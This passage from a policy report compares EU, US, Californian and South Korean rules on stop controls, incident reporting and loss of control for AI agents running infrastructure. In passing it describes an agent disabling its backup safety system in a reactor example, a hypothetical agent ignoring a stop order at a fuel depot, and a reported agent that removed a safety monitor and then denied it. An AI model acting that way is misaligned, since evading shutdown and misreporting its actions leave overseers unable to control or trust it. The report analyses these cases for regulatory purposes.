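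The act's own definition is broader and includes any component "the failure or malfunctioning of which endangers the health and safety" of people or property. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, kept those words in July 2026. They seem to cover an agent that could add a dangerous amount of chlorine, even if its vendor sold it as a way to save chemicals. Under the Omnibus, systems meant solely for optimisation or automation have no safety function, but that concerns a different part of the definition. The Commission needs to settle which reading applies in its final guidelines.

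The draft also tells authorities to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. This is sensible only if the agent cannot disable the backup, and in the worked example of the reactor the agent sometimes did disable it.

Some examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* are hard to tell apart. It classifies AI that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if the AI is meant to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown procedures, but not if an operator is meant to check the anomalies. A vendor might change a product's classification by rewriting its description.

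Medical AI mostly comes under the act as a regulated product or part of one. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* explains that such AI can be high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product is of a kind that an outside body must assess. The algorithm in an insulin pump would normally qualify, but a program that books appointments would not. The act separately lists AI that triages emergency patients or dispatches ambulances as high-risk.

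The EU AI Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 therefore does not require a stop function for an agent that recommends targets to a European army, although the army's own rules may require one. The exclusion would not cover a sale of the same agent to an electricity supplier.

### Postponed to 2027 and 2028

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union said technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Some delay was defensible because, without standards, providers would have had to guess what counts as an adequate stop button.

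The exemption for older systems is harder to defend. A vendor that lawfully sells one unit of a pump-control system in November 2027 can still sell identical units in 2029 without meeting Article 14. The exemption ends when the vendor significantly changes the design. Replacing an agent's language model would probably count as such a change, so the rules will probably apply to frequently updated agents sooner than to fixed controllers. The exemption also gives vendors a reason to delay upgrades, even those that make an agent safer. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

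### Emergency stops on machinery

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive that has similar rules on stopping. A machine must generally have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode and halts the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. The stop must stay in effect until somebody deliberately releases it, and releasing it must not restart the machine. Where machines work together, the controls must also stop related equipment if leaving it running would be dangerous.

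The regulation treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, so manufacturers may not rely on them alone. Once a person has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. A crane would breach that rule if the AI agent controlling it finished a lift before stopping, unless the extra movement was needed to stop safely.

Several provisions suit AI controllers well. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operator may change them in a way that could be dangerous, even while the machine is learning. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must stay within its defined task and space. It must also record changes to its software, which would help investigators find out whether an agent had loosened a limit. Losing a network connection must not cause a hazard. If the manufacturer has met this requirement, staff can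 disconnect a remote agent without first working out what the machine will do.

These rules apply to physical machines, so they would not cover an agent that only orders drugs or plans maintenance. The Omnibus also removed AI in machinery from the direct scope of Article 14. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Until then, a crane with an AI controller still needs an emergency stop, but the AI Act's oversight rules do not apply to its controller.

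### Reporting a loss of control

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most compute-intensive models to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it does not require an off switch. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), reportable incidents include "loss of control of a foundation model causing death or bodily injury". Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives the deadline as 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent.

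Suppose an agent filling a tank at the fuel depot ignores an order to stop. If the tank overflows and the vapour catches fire and burns one worker, the model's developer would probably have to report it. If the automatic trip closes the valve in time, nobody is hurt and this part of the law requires no report, although a safety engineer would want to investigate. The depot has no reporting duty under SB 53 in either case, so the developer may never learn what happened.

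Under *California SB 53* (2025), a model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count as an incident even if nobody is hurt, but only if the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model evades the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's agent, which removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so, might not have shown enough added risk to qualify. The developer makes the first judgement on this, which is a weakness in a law meant to inform outsiders.

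U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a far broader definition in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Their bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes any case in which an AI system "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms" or changes safety constraints without authorisation. The bill requires no injury and counts even an attempt as an "adverse AI incident", so it would cover the near miss at the depot. But the definition also includes any system that deviates from its operator's rules, so it would technically cover a chatbot that wrote three paragraphs when told to write two.

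The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers who deployed such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. However, the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could deploy a model that had resisted shutdown in every test. It would also not cover a small controller trained to run one gas plant. The bill has not passed, and it will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

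Stix and colleagues worry that without an agreed definition, people will raise the alarm over minor events and others will stop taking loss of control seriously. They would class an incident that burned one worker as only a "deviation", meaning a lesser mishap, but in California it would be a reportable loss of control. California's lower threshold is more useful to plant operators, because small failures give warning of large ones, but a law that triggered a national emergency response would need the higher threshold.

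### Who has to do what

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI in fields such as energy, drinking water, transport and medical devices, and requires the companies responsible to manage risks and provide human supervision. The act itself does not specify a stop control or a safe state. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. AI used solely for defence or national security is exempt.

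The termination methods in the US Senate's draft defence bill would not cover civilian infrastructure. Few binding laws so far seem to impose a general duty to be able to switch off AI in infrastructure.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Must a stop exist? | Must it lead to a safe state? | Who must test? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Adopted; applies from January 2027 | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | Manufacturer, before sale | Manufacturer |
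| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Adopted; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, where appropriate | Yes | Provider, before sale | Provider for the design, deployer for its use |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force | Only human supervision | Not specified | No specific stop test | Companies that supply or use the AI |
| Montana's act, as passed | In force | No | No | Nobody | Deployer, with no stated penalty |
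| Montana's act, as introduced | Never became law | Yes | Partly, through a fallback | Deployer | Deployer, with no stated penalty |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | No | No stop test | Developer, for reporting |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Proposal | No | No | Federal programme | Developer, for taking part |

Of the entries in the table, only Montana's abandoned draft would have required the organisation running the infrastructure to test its own fallback. A manufacturer's test before sale can't show whether the night shift knows how to run the pumps by hand, or whether somebody has given the agent a new password since the test.

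If someone is injured because a stop fails, ordinary liability law matters as much as any of these rules. A court might ask whether the operator took reasonable care, and a missing or untested shutdown would be evidence that it did not. A new EU directive, due to cover products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and will make it easier for injured people to claim from the maker of a defective AI system. But it may be hard to establish whether the fault lay in the model, the software around it or the plant's wiring.

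### Objections to a compulsory off switch

An attacker could misuse a compulsory off switch, just as an enemy could misuse a missile's termination code. The danger depends heavily on how many sites one switch controls. Suppose, for illustration, that a law requires a central switch that can disconnect the agents at 200 waterworks, and that each waterworks needs an emergency stop once in 20 years. The switch would then be useful ten times a year. If an intruder also used it once in 20 years to disconnect all 200 agents, there would be an average of ten wrongful stops a year, but all 200 would come on the same day, when there might not be enough engineers to run every site by hand.

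Separate switches at each waterworks would be just as useful in an emergency, and the intruder would have to break into 200 sites to cause the same disruption. A law could therefore require local control and leave any central switch optional. The Machinery Regulation also requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause a hazard, and this should apply to the stop control too.

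The other objection is that stopping can be dangerous, as with power grids and driverless cars. If a crane holds a steel plate with an electromagnet, cutting its power drops the plate. The Machinery Regulation exempts machines from the emergency stop requirement if a stop would not lessen the risk, and it forbids designs that drop what they are holding. A law that required every AI-controlled machine to lose power on command could injure people the AI had not endangered. Montana's first draft avoided this by requiring the AI's control to end without requiring the equipment to stop.
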